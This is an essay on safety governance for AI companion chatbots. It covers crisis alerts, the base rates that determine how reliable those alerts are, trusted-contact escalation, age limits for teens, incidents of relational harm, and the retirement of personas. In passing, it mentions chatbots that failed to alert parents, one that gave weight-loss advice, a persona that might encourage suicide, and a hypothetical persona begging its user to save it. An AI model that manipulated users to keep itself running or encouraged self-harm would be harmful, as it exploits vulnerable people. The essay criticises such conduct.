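A release test can't follow a real user from one week to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that does this for emergencies. When a conversation raises a serious safety concern, a specially trained model writes a short factual note called a safety summary. ChatGPT can use the note in a later conversation only if it is relevant to a serious risk. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, separate from the memory that personalises replies. Something close to this arrangement would ease the conflict between limiting memory and keeping users safe.

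In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't say whether these are relative increases or percentage points. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and those written without them.

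The lower score for accuracy matters because a mistake in a summary lasts longer than a mistake in a reply. If a summary recorded that a novelist had planned her own suicide, when she had been describing a character, ChatGPT might treat her warily until the summary expired. A company could reduce this risk by letting users see and correct their summaries, though some people might find them upsetting to read.

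OpenAI's system doesn't cover dependency, though OpenAI says it may explore extending the system to biology and cybersecurity. A companion company could use the same method for harms that develop more slowly, such as dependency. For example, it could keep a note that a user named Owen planned a week off on day 18 and came back on day 19. After his second failed attempt to take a break, the app might offer to turn off its notifications. Nobody has published a test of this, and many users would object to software that counts their failures.

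The amount of processing required is another limit. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* estimates that its method, which checks every message five times, processes about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot. A weekly check of each user's recent conversations would require less processing and would probably detect dependency soon enough.

### What an alert is worth

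How a company can respond to an alert depends on how often its alerts are right. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 weekly users and 0.15% of them are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate both for signs of suicidal planning and for heightened attachment. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
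|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 alerts, 1,350 (about 12%) are correct and the rest are false alarms.

If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each alert, the company would need about 1,890 hours a week, or 47 full-time staff. It could reduce this workload by adding a second, slower check. If that check kept 90% of the true alerts and removed 95% of the false ones, it would leave 1,215 true alerts and 499 false ones, so 71% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But it would also miss 135 people in danger, in addition to the 150 the first detector missed. The second check might do worse than this, because different models often misclassify the same messages.

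The company should therefore match its response to the harm a mistake would do. A gentler reply, or a question about how the user is feeling, does little harm to someone who is fine, so the chatbot can act on a weak signal. Reading a user's conversation is more intrusive, so it needs a stronger signal. A person should decide whether to tell a relative or the police, because with 12% of flags correct, a system that contacted them automatically would be wrong about seven times in eight.

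The loss of privacy grows with time. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, about 41% of users who were never at risk would trigger at least one in a year, if the errors fell at random. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who write horror stories or make dark jokes. Either way, if a company sends every alert to a reviewer, strangers will read the private conversations of many healthy users. The company should tell people this before they sign up, show reviewers only the passages they need, and delete the record of an alert once a reviewer clears it.

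These figures assume the rates from a general-purpose chatbot. If 1.5% of a companion app's users were at risk, 58% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A company that runs a companion app should estimate its own rate of at-risk users before adopting someone else's threshold.

### Crisis protocols with human escalation

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional way to involve a person the user knows:

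1. An adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the case, aiming to do so within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message contains no transcript.

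The design accounts for the arithmetic above by having a person review every case before a message goes out. It also lets users choose in advance whether to name someone, but this is also its main weakness, because the most isolated users may have nobody to name, and someone who is hiding suicidal thoughts may not want to. Users may also be less candid if they know a message might go out. OpenAI's announcement includes no data on how many people enrol or what happens after a notification.

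Similar alerts for parents have performed poorly in tests. A study by Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group, found that most of the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens failed, Chatterjee reports in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026). The chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend, and parents did not get alerts when users discussed self-harm and suicide. The group judged the product an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

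Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. With only four accounts, the failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, but the test still shows that parents can't rely on receiving an alert.

An auditor should therefore run the whole protocol, from a test user's first message to the notification on someone's phone. The protocol also needs a next step for a user who has already had several referrals, as OpenAI says Adam Raine had. If the user agrees, a trained person could then join the conversation, instead of the chatbot showing the same phone number again.

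### Age checks and limits for under-18s

Several of these controls depend on knowing which users are children. OpenAI predicts whether a user is under 18 and, if so, applies stricter limits, including on emotional reliance. It tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour towards teenagers with those protections on, so the scores apply only to teenagers the system has recognised. A teenager it mistakes for an adult gets the adult rules. The system can also mistake adults for teenagers, in which case they lose features and may have to prove their age.

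Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November, Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. eSafety notes that parents can see reports on their child's activity.

Child safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages. A guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says that users entered their own date of birth and could easily give a false one, though it was apparently written before the ban took effect. The company announced a new age-assurance system along with the ban.

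The ban should prevent new dependency among the teenagers it reaches, since they can't form much of a relationship with a character they can't chat with. To assess its effect on those who were already attached, an auditor would want to know how many accounts the company reclassified, how many of those users moved to other apps, and how they were doing a month later.

### An incident category for relational harm

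A company needs a rule for when slow harm counts as an incident. It could open one when a user says they have tried and failed to cut down and are losing sleep, work or friends, when a relative reports a serious change, or when monitoring finds the same pattern for four weeks. The incident would date from the day the company first had enough information to act, so no one would have to determine exactly when Owen became dependent.

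Clause 10.2 requires a company that finds a nonconformity to look for its cause and for similar cases. If failing to act on a pattern like Owen's counted as a nonconformity, staff would need to search for other users who announced a break and returned within a day, and check whether a notification had brought them back.

For the outside part of the control, relatives and friends need a way to report concerns, which A.8.3 already requires in general terms. The company should also share anonymised summaries with a regulator or research body, because a pattern that looks like chance in one small app may be obvious when data from ten apps is combined.

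User reports have worked when the fault was easy to see, as with the eating-disorder chatbot that gave weight-loss advice, but they are untested for dependency. A report from a relative also creates a privacy problem, since the relative may be an estranged husband trying to find out what his wife tells the chatbot. Staff can accept the information and act on it without confirming that she has an account.

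### Changing or ending a persona

The standard's guidance suggests telling users a system's expected lifetime and any changes in how it works, and keeping a plan for rolling back an update or switching off features. A companion company could apply this by promising to give users 60 days' notice before it retires a persona, provide a copy of their conversations, and restore the old version if serious complaints pass a set level.

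The plan needs an exception for danger. If a persona has begun to encourage suicide, two months' notice would be reckless. The plan should also cover a sale or bankruptcy. The staff who know the users may already have left by then, so the company would have to set aside money for the plan in advance.

Character.AI gave its teenage users 27 days' notice and a shrinking time limit. That was probably kinder than an overnight closure, but a gradual ending also prolongs use of a product the company has decided is unsuitable. Luka and OpenAI both restored older versions after complaints, so reversal is possible. These cases don't establish how much notice is best, or whether the persona should take part. If it does, the farewell rule should apply, because a persona that begs its user to save it would be manipulating them.

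### A sample statement of applicability

Lantern is a fictional companion app for adults. It has 40,000 weekly users, and its owner licenses the language model from a larger company. This extract from Lantern's statement of applicability lists the additions to the 38 controls in Annex A, along with two measures the owner considered and rejected. A full statement would also cover those 38 controls.

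"Well supported" means measurements show that the control has its intended immediate effect. "Plausible" means there is evidence for part of the control or for the reasoning behind it. "Untested" means the control is supported mainly by argument.

| Control at Lantern | Decision and reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians assess every change to memory, voice or persona | Included, because the app exists to form relationships | Plausible |
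| No bonus or release decision depends on time spent | Included, because Lantern earns more when users stay | Untested |
| Replies to goodbyes contain no plea, question or teaser | Included, because users may feel pressed to stay | Plausible |
| Every new model version must pass long-conversation tests, including versions from the supplier | Included, because short tests miss some failures | Well supported, for finding faults in the chatbot |
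| Weekly check for failed attempts to cut down, with notes deleted after 30 days | Included, because no single message shows dependency | Plausible, with results so far only for self-harm and violence |
| A trained person reviews serious alerts within an hour, with a further step if a referral has failed | Included, because some users will be suicidal | Plausible, with better replies measured but not the effect of escalation |
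| Incident category for relational harm, with a form for relatives | Included, because dependent users seldom complain | Untested |
| 60 days' notice before a persona ends, except in an emergency | Included, because users may grieve | Untested |
| Hourly reminders that the companion is not human | Excluded beyond what the law requires, because users know and some may be hurt | Untested, with reasons for doubt |
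| Automatic messages to relatives | Excluded, because most alerts would be false | Arithmetic above |

Lantern would need more staff than its size suggests. With the same detector and the same 0.15% at risk, it would receive about 453 alerts a week, and 54 of them would be correct. Two full-time reviewers could read them all. But to answer every alert within an hour, Lantern would need someone on duty all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least five people. It might share a night team with other small companies.

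Clause 8.3 requires Lantern to verify that its treatment of each risk is effective, so an auditor could ask how Lantern plans to test the rows marked "untested". When Lantern first retires a persona, it could randomly assign half of that persona's users to receive 60 days' notice and the other half 90, and survey both groups before and afterwards. If the persona had 600 users and most of them replied, the survey could detect a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. To detect a smaller difference, several companies would have to pool their results.
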